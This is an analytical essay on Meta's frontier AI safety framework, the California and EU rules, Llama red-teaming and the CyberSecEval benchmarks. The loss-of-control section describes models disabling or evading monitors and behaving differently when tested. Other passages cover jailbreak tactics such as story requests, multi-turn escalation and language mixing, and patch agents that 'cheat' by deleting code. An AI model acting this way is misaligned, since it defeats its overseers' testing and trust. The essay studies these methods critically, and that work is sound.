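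Under the table's critical row, Meta may deploy a model only if it has defined, put in place and validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It may continue development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase the table doesn't define. The text that follows is firmer, saying Meta will continue development only if it has completed its risk assessments and its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. Meta also acknowledges that the security such a model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development".

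Together, these passages still forbid Meta to continue developing a critical model without adequate safeguards, which is roughly what it promised in Seoul, although version 2's scope section no longer mentions Seoul. But version 1.1 required Meta to pause first and investigate afterwards, while version 2 lets it continue without pausing if its officials already believe their safeguards are good enough. Version 2 is stricter in one respect, because it drops the explicit procedure for adding a scenario and moving a critical model down to high.

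### The new numbers

Version 2 gives pass marks for some tests. For hacking, Meta begins with simple challenges and gives the model ten tries at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats its risk as high and holds back deployment until harder tests determine the rating. This first screen is fairly cautious, because a model that succeeded on only about 13% of tries would reach 75% over ten tries if every challenge were equally hard and the tries were independent. To keep the high rating after the harder tests, a model might have to break through a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm, or produce working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

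The figures for biology are much looser. When a model is above the moderate threshold, Meta wants evidence that it reliably refuses dangerous requests. On BioTIER, a test of such refusals from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Meta would accept safe responses to 80% of requests, and to 40% when the tester uses typical jailbreaks. A model could give unsafe responses to 60% of the jailbroken requests and still pass. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, a person who tried three times would get at least one unsafe response about 94% of the time. This is a weak standard for deciding that safeguards have brought a dangerous model back to moderate risk, although one unsafe response is far from enough to produce a weapon, and Meta offers the figures only as an illustration that it may tighten.

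### Loss of control

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Version 2 treats deception as part of the danger, while Version 1.1 mentioned it only as something that might make tests unreliable.

Meta treats the failure of either of two safeguards that people rely on, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, as a catastrophic outcome. Testing might fail because AI development outpaces it, or because a model behaves differently once people start using it. Monitoring might fail because a model disables the monitors or learns to evade them. Meta doesn't try to list every disaster that an uncontrolled system might cause.

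The tests have two stages. In the first, staff check for simpler abilities, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or carrying out a hidden side task without spoiling the main one. A model with any of these abilities goes on to harder tests, which check whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, and whether it can recognise a test, adjust its behaviour to please its developers and avoid detection. A model also counts as having the second ability if Meta can't rule it out with reasonable confidence, which rightly puts the burden of proof on Meta.

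Every threshold in the framework depends on tests, and all of those tests could become less reliable at once if a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Outside testers might notice signs of this that Meta's staff miss, but their independence doesn't solve the problem, because a model could recognize their tests too.

Meta also sets example limits for behaviour. Models with certain abilities should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and at most 50% on a test of harmful conduct by AI agents. A model can meet both limits and still misbehave often. Meta uses the limits alongside other evidence and may revise them.

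### One model under both versions

Suppose a developer that follows Meta's rules has built a model called Tern and plans to publish its weights. The developer's staff train away the refusals and run an uplift study, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They recruit 150 teams with little laboratory training and split them into three groups of 50. In the group with only the internet, four teams produce a workable plan. In the group with the internet and the best AI model already on the market, 20 do. In the group with the internet and Tern, 23 do.

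Tern raises the success rate from 8% with the internet alone to 46%, a gain of 38 percentage points. It adds six points over the model already on the market, with a standard error of about ten points.

The rating depends on which control group is used. Version 1.1's glossary describes the control group in an uplift study as people with textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". Compared with that group, the uplift is six points, which chance could easily explain. Tern also doesn't uniquely enable the scenario, since 20 teams succeeded with a different model. The developer rates Tern's risk as moderate and publishes the weights.

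Under version 2, the developer has to consider whether Tern could be a material factor in the scenario, and a gain of 38 points suggests that it could. Meta also rewrote the "net new" criterion to compare each disaster with what people could do without general-purpose AI. If the developer applies that comparison to Tern, its risk is high. Version 2 has testers assume that people who download weights may retrain the model, so refusals would not lower the risk to moderate. The developer would probably have to keep Tern's weights private and rely on filters and monitoring.

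But version 2 doesn't guarantee the stricter result, though it makes it more likely. The "net new" criterion governs which disasters the framework covers and doesn't settle how to score a particular model. Version 2 also keeps the old definition of an uplift study, which includes existing AI models. A manager who relied on that definition would again arrive at six points, call Tern's contribution immaterial and publish the model.

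One argument for the lenient comparison is that withholding Tern does little good if attackers can use a rival's model instead. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Meta, notes that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead. It also warns that comparing each model with its competitors can produce "risk creep". If four developers each add six points in turn, the success rate rises by 24 points, yet every model passes. The comparison also leaves out that a rival's model may be closed, and so easier to control than downloaded copies of Tern.

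Suppose a more capable successor, Tern 2, lets 30 of 50 teams do something that no team can do with any other tool. If the developer still plans to publish the weights and can't prevent misuse, Tern 2 is critical under both versions. Under version 1.1, work stops. The developer could resume by finding a mitigation or another barrier, or by dropping its plan for open weights, because the threshold applies only to risks that the developer can't mitigate "in the proposed deployment context". Under version 2, work continues only if validated safeguards reduce the risk. Both versions would probably lead to a closed release if the filters work, but version 1.1 makes the developer stop work while it finds out whether they do.

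### Who decides, and who can change the rules

Under version 2, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk threshold. One passage allows either of them to approve a deployment, but another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer is Alexandr Wang, whose division builds Muse. He is responsible for producing the models, but he also has the main say in judging how dangerous they are and supervises the director who runs the risk assessment.

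Meta promises to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously and to protect them from retaliation, but the reports go to Meta's internal governance staff and to the same two officials.

Outside experts have a smaller part. Meta consults them on threat scenarios and tests "where appropriate" or "where relevant", and works with some on its tests of biological safeguards. For certain catastrophic risks, a footnote requires the workshops that identify new dangers to include government officials. The framework does not require anyone outside Meta to test the finished model or agree with its rating. By contrast, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the testing organisation wrote for a hypothetical developer, has a separate heading for independent external assessors.

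Meta promises to publish a report covering its assessments, test results, reasons for release and the access it gave to external evaluators. The report should appear "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so it need not come before deployment, and Meta may redact trade secrets. Meta's judgement already mattered in the first year of version 2, when Meta (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1 as high risk before mitigations, judged that its mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and released it.

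Meta can also amend the framework on its own. It promises a review at least every 12 months, after which the same two officials confirm the new text and Meta publishes it with a justification in the change log. In the April 2026 log, Meta recorded the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" but gave no reason for it.

Zuckerberg's August 2026 plan, described in Meta's essay, would also have the company's independent board of directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. If those criteria include the framework's thresholds, the two officials could no longer change the thresholds alone.

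This could be a useful check, because directors don't have a product launch to protect the way the head of a laboratory does. But Zuckerberg did not say whether the review comes before release, whether the board can block a model, or whether anyone outside Meta will see the findings.

Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, described the body as a new, independent committee of the board, and thought the test would be whether it could stop a release under heavy commercial pressure. He also noted that Zuckerberg's shares, which carry extra votes, let him effectively choose the directors. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports that on October 20 holding companies linked to Zuckerberg had about 56.1% of the votes and approved a new class of non-voting shares by written consent, without a shareholder meeting. A special committee of independent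 directors had recommended the plan, but no other shareholder had to approve it. The new shares let Meta raise money without diluting the existing votes.

The directors' expertise is another concern. A version of Meta's *Management* page from before the essay listed mostly company founders, investors and executives, and no director's biography mentioned a career in AI safety or biosecurity. Directors can hire specialists, and an independent laboratory's report would give them something to compare with the one from Meta's own staff, but Zuckerberg didn't commit them to asking for an independent report.

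### What California and the EU require

These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but California has since given them some legal force. Senate Bill 53, Senator Wiener's successor to the bill that Newsom vetoed, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, set thresholds, apply mitigations and use third parties.

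Parts of version 2 closely resemble California's law. Meta's compute threshold matches the law's, and its provisions on whistleblowers, reports about internal use and justifications for amendments all have counterparts there. Meta probably wrote these parts with the law in mind.

The law requires a developer to follow its own safety framework but lets it choose the risk thresholds. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework or a materially false statement about it. The developer can change its thresholds if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Meta could therefore be penalized for ignoring its rule on critical models, but it would face much less risk if it first weakened the rule and explained the change.

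SB 53 requires neither outside testing nor the yearly outside audit that the vetoed bill would have required. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no third-party evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

The EU's AI Act regulates developers' safety work more than their published frameworks. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duty to write a safety framework comes from the code of practice that Meta refused to sign. Meta must therefore show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act,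 and it can offer its own framework as part of the evidence.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties. When Meta launched Muse Wonder in October, Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that publishing the weights would affect how Meta files in Europe. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, so a frontier model needs an evaluation whether or not its weights are open.

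The Act lets the developer carry out that evaluation itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, and its AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so when the developer's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Meta could be fined for refusing access. This is the closest either law comes to a compulsory outside test, but the Commission must choose to use the power, and Meta can release a model without waiting for such an evaluation.

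## Meta's red teaming of the Llama models, 2023 to 2025

Meta was testing its models well before it wrote a framework for acting on the results. Its early argument for doing its own testing relied on the Llama models, whose research papers described the tests in some detail. In April 2025, however, Meta released Llama 4 without a research paper, publishing only a web announcement and a model card, which is a short data sheet about the model.

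### Llama 2: 350 people looking for bad answers

More than 350 employees, contract workers and people from outside vendors red-teamed Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) lists their fields, including cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, civil rights and creative writing. Biology and chemistry are not on the list, which may be incomplete.

Each tester received definitions of the risks and a few examples, joined a team working on one kind of harm or attack, and rated how risky each conversation was. The harms included crime planning, human trafficking, drugs, sexual content, privacy violations and unqualified medical or financial advice. Testers could often get past an early version's refusals by asking for a song or a story. Meta used the conversations as training data, then had testers attack the new version.

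Meta measured progress by the number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a prohibited answer. For its smallest model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Each new version also refused, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds.

A falling rate of successful attacks can mean that the model has become harder to fool, or that testers are repeating tricks Meta has already trained it to resist. Testing by new attackers can help distinguish the two. Outside researchers ran their own attacks for *HarmBench* (2024) and found that the Llama 2 chat models resisted many of them better than any other model tested, so Meta's work on refusals seems to have been effective.

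Meta said much less about weapons. It tested whether the models could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, but it didn't describe the tests and reported only that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated".

According to The Information, senior leaders at Meta and some of the researchers who had worked on Llama 2 also thought its safeguards made it too "safe", because it avoided so many contentious questions. A model that refuses harmless requests is a worse product, and Meta was entitled to fix it. But Meta then wanted its next model to refuse less while also judging whether that model was safe enough.

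### Llama 3: a better description, with private benchmarks

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described a red team of experts in cybersecurity, attacks on machine learning, responsible AI and platform abuse, along with content specialists for particular regions, but did not say how many people were on it. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly*, published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, mentions both internal and external experts, but not how many were external or what they were free to report.

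Meta's red team found that long conversations were more dangerous than single questions, because a tester could begin innocently and escalate. Mixing languages also helped testers get harmful responses, and early versions of the models could run a harmful search when a tester bundled it with harmless ones. Meta used these findings to create training data and to build benchmarks with more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability.

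Meta measured how often the models gave a prohibited answer and how often they refused a harmless request. Measuring both was sensible because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first measure. On these benchmarks, the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, was at least as safe as two competing systems in every supported language when Meta ran it with Llama Guard, a separate filter.

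But Meta had written the benchmarks and kept them private, so readers had to take the comparison on trust. Meta acknowledged that nobody outside the company could reproduce the numbers, and it didn't name the competitors for that reason.

### The chemical and biological uplift study

Meta's most ambitious safety experiment on Llama 3 tested whether the model helped people plan a chemical or biological attack. Meta designed the experiment with outside weapons experts.

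1. Meta recruited participants and put them in teams of two. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience in science or operations.
2. It gave the control teams the internet only. The other teams had the internet and Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of scientific papers.
3. Each team had six hours to write a fictitious plan covering four stages of an attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it.
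4. Specialists scored every stage for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds to reduce individual bias, and Meta pooled the results into one score per plan.

Teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher than teams without it. The result was the same when Meta looked separately at chemical and biological scenarios, and at two sizes of the model. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely.

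The design had strengths. Comparing Llama with the internet alone is stricter than the comparison with other AI models that Meta's 2025 framework allowed. The added tools also made the test more like a determined attacker's setup. If Llama 3 had turned novices' hopeless plans into good ones, this study would probably have detected it.

It is harder to determine how large an effect the study could have missed, because Meta published no scores, margin of error or number of participants. (The same paper reports that a separate study of hacking had 62 participants.) Meta mentioned a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size, but did not state the size it had chosen.

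To see why that matters, suppose each group had 30 teams, specialists scored plans out of 100, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points. With these invented numbers, the Llama teams would need to score about 10 points higher on average for the difference to be statistically significant. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 15 points but would usually miss a gain of five. If half the teams worked on biology, the study could reliably detect a gain for biology alone only if it were about 21 points or more. Small groups make a null result more likely, so finding no significant gain in the subgroups adds less reassurance than it seems to.

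Pooling the four stages could also hide a large gain at the stage where most attackers get stuck. If the stages counted equally, a 12-point gain there would raise the overall score by only three points.

The study couldn't rule out uplift for trained specialists, since no team had more than moderate skill. It also couldn't measure help over weeks of laboratory work, when a person might ask a model why an experiment keeps failing. Leaving out that work could make the study understate the risk, but it could also make the study overstate it, because a team with an excellent written plan might still be unable to carry it out.

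The paper reported "no significant uplift", which is a statistical result. Meta's July announcement more loosely reported no "meaningful uplift", which sounds like a finding that any effect was small. Without the numbers, readers can't tell whether the study supported the second claim.

### What Meta disclosed about Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open such releases are, found no research paper for Maverick. The safety evidence is therefore mostly in Meta's model card (2025) and its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025).

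| | Llama 3 and 3.1 (2024) | Llama 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | Fields of expertise, no headcount | Nearly the same fields, no headcount |
| Chemical and biological tests | An uplift study with a described design | "Expert-designed and other targeted evaluations", with no design described |
| Result of those tests | No significant uplift, low risk | None stated |
| Hacking | Several tests, with figures | A short description and a one-sentence conclusion that catastrophic outcomes were not plausible |
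| Figures on unsafe answers | Charts comparing Llama with unnamed competitors | None |

The model cards didn't change much between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. Like the Llama 4 card, the Llama 3.1 card, which Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* reproduces, mentions uplift testing without giving the result. But readers of the Llama 3.1 card could find the details in a long paper, and Llama 4 had no such paper.

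Other American developers were publishing much more by then. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, found about one page on the gravest risks in Meta's card, with "minimal details" and no quantitative results. It counted 36 such pages from Anthropic, 16 from OpenAI and eight from Google DeepMind for their models of that period. DeepSeek and xAI had published nothing comparable. Page counts are a crude measure, but Meta could have included some quantitative results even in a single page.

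Meta reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also described a new automated red-teaming system, GOAT, which imitates moderately skilled attackers over several turns of conversation so that human testers can look for less familiar problems. That is a good use of automation, but Meta's announcement doesn't include GOAT's results.

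One defence of the thin disclosure is that Llama 4 wasn't at the very front of the field. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking when Meta released it. Attackers could perhaps have got similar help from other models.

However, Llama 4 was much better at science than Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the 2024 uplift study. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Llama 4 Maverick scored 69.8% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 49.0%. The study's null result therefore couldn't substitute for a new study of Llama 4. Meta's framework, published two months before Llama 4's release, listed uplift studies as a possible test, but Meta didn't report whether it ran one for Llama 4 or which risk threshold it assigned to the model.

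The missing results also seem hard to reconcile with Meta's 2023 promises to the White House, if those covered Llama 4. A finding of little or no uplift is unlikely to have been too dangerous to publish.

### Tests of a model that users can change

All these results apply to Llama as Meta tested it, and they may no longer hold once someone downloads the weights and alters the model.

In *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*, the Center for AI Policy complained that, as far as it could tell, Meta's 2024 tests for catastrophic risks used only the version of the model that Meta had trained to be safe. The group called this a closed-source safety test of an open-source system. If that is right, refusals may have held back some teams in the uplift study, and the result would be weaker evidence about a model that does not refuse.

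Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter cut prohibited answers by about 65% on average across Meta's benchmarks, but users can run Llama without it. When Meta tested Llama 4 in common uses, it measured the model and the filter together. Meta also published base versions of its models without the chat versions' safety training, and warned in the Llama 2 paper that users of the base versions needed to take extra care.

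Meta says developers should test and adjust Llama for their own products. This is reasonable to expect of a company building a customer-service chatbot, which wants its product to behave well, but someone who wants to cause harm has no reason to do that work.

### The LMArena episode

Meta's launch of Llama 4 also led to a public dispute over which version of the model had earned an advertised score. On the website LMArena, people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta's announcement advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That score put the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

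The public couldn't download the experimental version of Maverick used on LMArena. Users noticed that the Maverick they could download behaved differently, and LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that in these, the experimental model gave long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to human voters. It added that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena also changed its rules.

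Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", according to a Verge report archived by the AI Incident Database. Meta described the model as optimised for chat, and said it was curious to see what developers would do with the open version. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* covers a separate rumour, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions used to grade it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, called that "simply not true".

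Meta has a partial defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena hadn't expressly banned customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta used the customised model's score to promote the public version. The public version ranked below three older models on LMArena, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

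Meta had also tried many versions on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 43 private Meta models there, 27 of them on the main leaderboard. Developers normally try many versions, but publishing only the best result inflates the score. If 27 equally good models each had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 20 points too high.

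LMArena measures popularity, so the episode isn't evidence that Meta misreported a safety test. But safety results could also fail to match the released model if a company tested a cautious version and then trained it to refuse less before release. Outsiders caught the difference on LMArena within days because they could run the public model through the same test. They couldn't repeat Meta's safety benchmarks, which were private, or its chemical and biological tests of Llama 4, for which Meta had published neither a method nor a result.

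## CyberSecEval, Meta's public tests of cyber risk

Meta has been more open about its tests for hacking. In December 2023 it began publishing CyberSecEval, a series of cybersecurity tests for AI models. It has released most of the questions and code, so anyone can run them on any model. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious-code prompts, CyberSecEval is the longest-running cybersecurity suite for language models.

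Some of the tests measure how much a model could help an attacker, and others measure how risky it is to build a product on the model. The 2025 additions measure how useful a model is to defenders. A high score can therefore be good or bad, depending on the test.

| Release | Test | Material | Scoring | Scores at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (December 2023) | Insecure code | Flawed passages from open-source programs in eight languages | Rule-based detector | Insecure code in 30% of answers on average |
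| 1 | Help with attacks | 1,000 requests in ten categories | A second model judges | 52% compliance |
| 2 (April 2024) | Prompt injection (planted text that makes a model disobey its developer) | 251 cases, 15 techniques | A second model judges | 26% to 41% of attacks worked |
| 2 | Abuse of a code-running tool | 500 requests | A second model judges | 35% compliance |
| 2 | Exploiting flaws | Small, mostly computer-generated programs | The program's own output | Most models scored 0 on buffer overflows |
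| 3 (July 2024) | Phishing | 250 conversations with simulated victims | A second model, checked by four people | Llama 3 405B 2.62 out of 5, GPT-4 Turbo 2.90 |
| 3 | Hacking without human help | 85 runs by four models against a Windows machine | Models judge the transcripts | No success on the most serious steps |
| 3 | Human uplift | 62 people | A reviewer checks their terminal logs | No significant uplift |
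| 4 (2025) | AutoPatchBench: repairing flaws | 136 real flaws in C and C++ code | Tests of the repaired program | |
| 4 | CyberSOCEval: malware analysis | 609 multiple-choice questions | Exact match | 23% to 34% |
| 4 | CyberSOCEval: threat reports | 588 multiple-choice questions | Exact match | 43% to 53% |

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are for older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

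### One coding question, from prompt to verdict

The oldest test measures how often a model writes insecure code. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, built it around a detector with 189 rules for patterns associated with 50 known kinds of weakness. They ran the detector over open-source programs and turned the flaws it found into test questions. In the "autocomplete" version, the model gets the ten lines before the flaw and continues the code. In the "instruct" version, it gets a plain-language request for similar code.

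Here is a shortened, invented autocomplete question in the language C:

```c
void greet(char *input) {
    char name[16];
    /* use strcpy to copy the name */
```

The original programmer's next line was `strcpy(name, input);`, which copies text without checking that it fits. If somebody enters a name of 40 characters, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker may be able to use this to take over the program.

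If the model also writes `strcpy(name, input);`, the detector recognises the pattern and the model fails the question. If it writes `snprintf(name, sizeof(name), "%s", input);`, which stops copying when the space is full, it passes. The model's score is the share of questions it passes.

The detector can be wrong, because it looks for risky habits and doesn't run the program. It could fail a harmless `strcpy` that copies the word "Bob", and pass a hand-written loop that overruns the space in just the same way. Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 answers per language by hand to measure this. They found that 96% of the answers the detector flagged were insecure, but that it caught only 79% of the insecure ones. If those rates hold generally, the reported 30% of insecure answers corresponds to a true figure of about 36%. (The 2026 review notes that they published no statistic on how well human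 raters agreed.)

*Rethinking CyberSecEval* (Hariharan, Majid and colleagues, 2024) found that many of Meta's code samples, like my example, contained comments mentioning the insecure practice, and that models did 12.2% to 22.2% better without them. A model that uses `strcpy` after a comment asking for it is at least partly following an instruction.

The first release is best known for finding that better coding models write less secure code. I suspect the scoring exaggerates this. Bhatt and colleagues measured code quality by how closely an answer resembled the original code, which contained the flaw, so a model that copies the flaw scores higher on quality and lower on security. But Meta's larger Llama 3 models also wrote more insecure code than the smallest one, so the finding doesn't depend on that measure alone.

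Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), at Columbia University, objected that CyberSecEval's coding tasks were unclear and impractical, and that it did not properly test whether secure code also worked. Newer tests do, including SecCodePLT, which *aiXamine* (2025) describes as running each answer in a sealed environment and checking whether it works and is secure.

### Why refusing everything is not a good score

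The first release also included 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. Security staff wrote sentence fragments and combined them, and a Llama model varied the wording. The models tested in 2023 complied with 52% of the requests, and a somewhat different group tested in spring 2024 complied with 28%.

Models could produce that apparent progress simply by refusing more requests of every kind. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) therefore added harmless requests that sound suspicious and measured the false refusal rate, which is the percentage of those requests that a model refuses.

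Suppose testers send three models 1,000 requests for help with attacks and 500 harmless ones, such as how to scan your own network for open ports.

- Model A helps with 280 of the attacks and refuses 50 of the harmless requests. It has a compliance rate of 28% and a false refusal rate of 10%.
- Model B helps with 100 attacks and refuses 350 harmless requests, for rates of 10% and 70%.
- Model C refuses everything, for rates of 0% and 100%.

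Model C is the safest if judged only on the attacks, but it is useless to people who defend networks. In Meta's 2024 results, several models had false refusal rates below 15%. Meta's own CodeLlama-70B had the highest rate, 70%, and Meta deserves some credit for publishing that.

The same trade-off applies to filters. In tests of Llama 3 405B, the Llama Guard 3 filter cut compliance with attack requests by about half when Meta applied it to both questions and answers. In that setup, it also blocked 10% of the harmless requests, compared with 2% when Meta filtered only the answers.

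Both rates describe a model as its developer releases it. For an open-weight model like Llama, tests of what the model can do once it no longer refuses are more important.

### How Google raised the exploit scores

The second release included such tests. In each one, a model has to find an input that exploits a flaw in a program of about 100 lines. Meta's software generates most of the programs at random, so a model can't have memorised their answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests, which use the same kind of flaw as the `strcpy` example. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense".

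Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, ran the tests again. They noticed that Meta's prompt made the model answer without writing out any reasoning. With that prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 on one try and 0.20 when they counted the best of 20. When they let the same model reason, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, it scored 0.71 on one try and 1.00 within ten tries.

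On a harder set of memory tests, the Google researchers' method raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.76. But they found that some of the test programs were easy to crash in a way Meta hadn't intended. When those crashes were excluded, the score was 0.55. Meta's tests had therefore understated the model's ability because of the prompt and overstated it because of the unintended crashes. The researchers could find both problems because Meta had published everything they needed.

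Meta was slower to act on the first problem. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, cited Google's result but tested Llama 3 405B on the exploit challenges with a single prompt and no tools, leaving the better method for future work. Meta released the weights that same month. It also let the model try to hack a Windows machine by itself, again without advanced prompting, and judged the risk of autonomous attacks low after every attempted exploit failed. Wan and colleagues admitted that skilled attackers might do better with more preparation. Not testing this before the release was a serious omission because Meta can't take the weights back.

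Even so, the low rating was probably right for 2024. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought models needed to improve a lot before they would matter to working security researchers. But models improved quickly. Google Project Zero (2024) announced that a successor to their system had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program.

Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reports that by July 2026 a Microsoft system had scored 95.95% on CyberGym, which requires working exploits for known software flaws. Meta's 100-line puzzles are too easy to show differences between models that capable. Meta seems to have learned from the episode, since its 2026 framework gives a model ten tries at each of the simpler hacking challenges.

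Meta's cyber tests also partly address the Center for AI Policy's complaint about testing only the safety-trained Llama. Meta used a "helpful-only" version without that training for the phishing test and a version it called "unmoderated" for the hacking tests.

### The human uplift study

Wan and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3 405B made people better hackers. They recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security. The other half were not security experts but had technical backgrounds and could use a Linux terminal.

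Each person attacked two practice machines from Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service. They had an hour for each machine, with a search engine for the first and a search engine and Llama for the second. Each attack had four phases: scanning the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it, and gaining full control. A reviewer checked the terminal logs to see which phases people had completed and when.

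The 31 novices completed 32 phases without Llama and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. Those who reached the same phases in both hours were about nine minutes faster per phase with Llama. None of them gained full control of a machine either way. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with Llama. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts).

Unlike the chemical and biological study, this one came with enough figures for a rough check of what it could have detected. The novices completed 71 phases in total. By the standard formula for the test that Wan and colleagues used, which compares how quickly two groups reach a milestone, that number gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if Llama roughly doubled the rate at which novices completed phases. If Llama had raised the rate by half, which I would call a moderate effect, the study would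 have missed it about six times in ten. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a doubling. (The formula treats phases as independent, which isn't quite true, so these figures are approximate.)

Meta would have needed about 11 times as many completed phases, or around 350 novices, to reliably detect a true gain of 22%. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that their study could detect only large effects, but they also called the uplift "negligible". The data don't support that, because they make a very large effect unlikely but don't rule out a moderate one.

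Another problem is that everyone used Llama in the second hour, although Meta randomised which machine people attacked first. Practice from the first hour could have made Llama look more helpful than it was, while tiredness or an upcoming meeting could have made it look less helpful. Meta could have avoided this by using separate groups with and without the model, the design that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes. It could also have kept its own design and had half the participants use Llama first.

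The machines were among the easiest on the service, and an hour is a short time. A model might help more, or less, with a harder target over several weeks. Still, Wan and colleagues disclosed nearly all of these limits, including a Llama outage that made seven experts finish on a later day, so readers can judge how much to trust the study.

### The turn to defence in 2025

The fourth release focuses on defense. Meta's *Introducing AutoPatchBench* (2025) presented a test in which an AI system has to repair flaws in real C and C++ programs. The test contains 136 flaws found by automated testing, each with a verified fix.

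Repairs are hard to score because a model can stop a crash without fixing the underlying fault. Meta found that models sometimes "cheated" in this way by changing or removing code, according to a passage Hasnain quotes in *Introducing AutoPatchBench*. Vaughan (2026), in *PatchBench*, summarises a later study of a different test, in which checking only for the crash made agents look 1.83 times as successful as they were. The agents in that study also often reproduced the developers' own fixes from memory. The same could happen with AutoPatchBench, because its flaws and their fixes are public.

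Meta worked with the security company CrowdStrike on *CyberSOCEval*. Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) ran malicious programs in a sealed environment and wrote questions about the resulting logs and about 45 published reports on attackers. A question may have several right answers, and a model gets credit only if it picks all of them and no others. Random guessing would score about 0.6% on the malware questions and 1.7% on the report questions.

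Llama models drafted most of the questions, and people then checked and edited them. Deason and colleagues warned that this could bias the results in favour of Llama models.

Cyber Security News reported that the first published malware scores were 15% to 28%. A Microsoft team then found a bug in the test code, the kind of outside correction an open benchmark is meant to allow. Meta fixed the bug, thanked the team by name, and raised the range to 23% to 34%.

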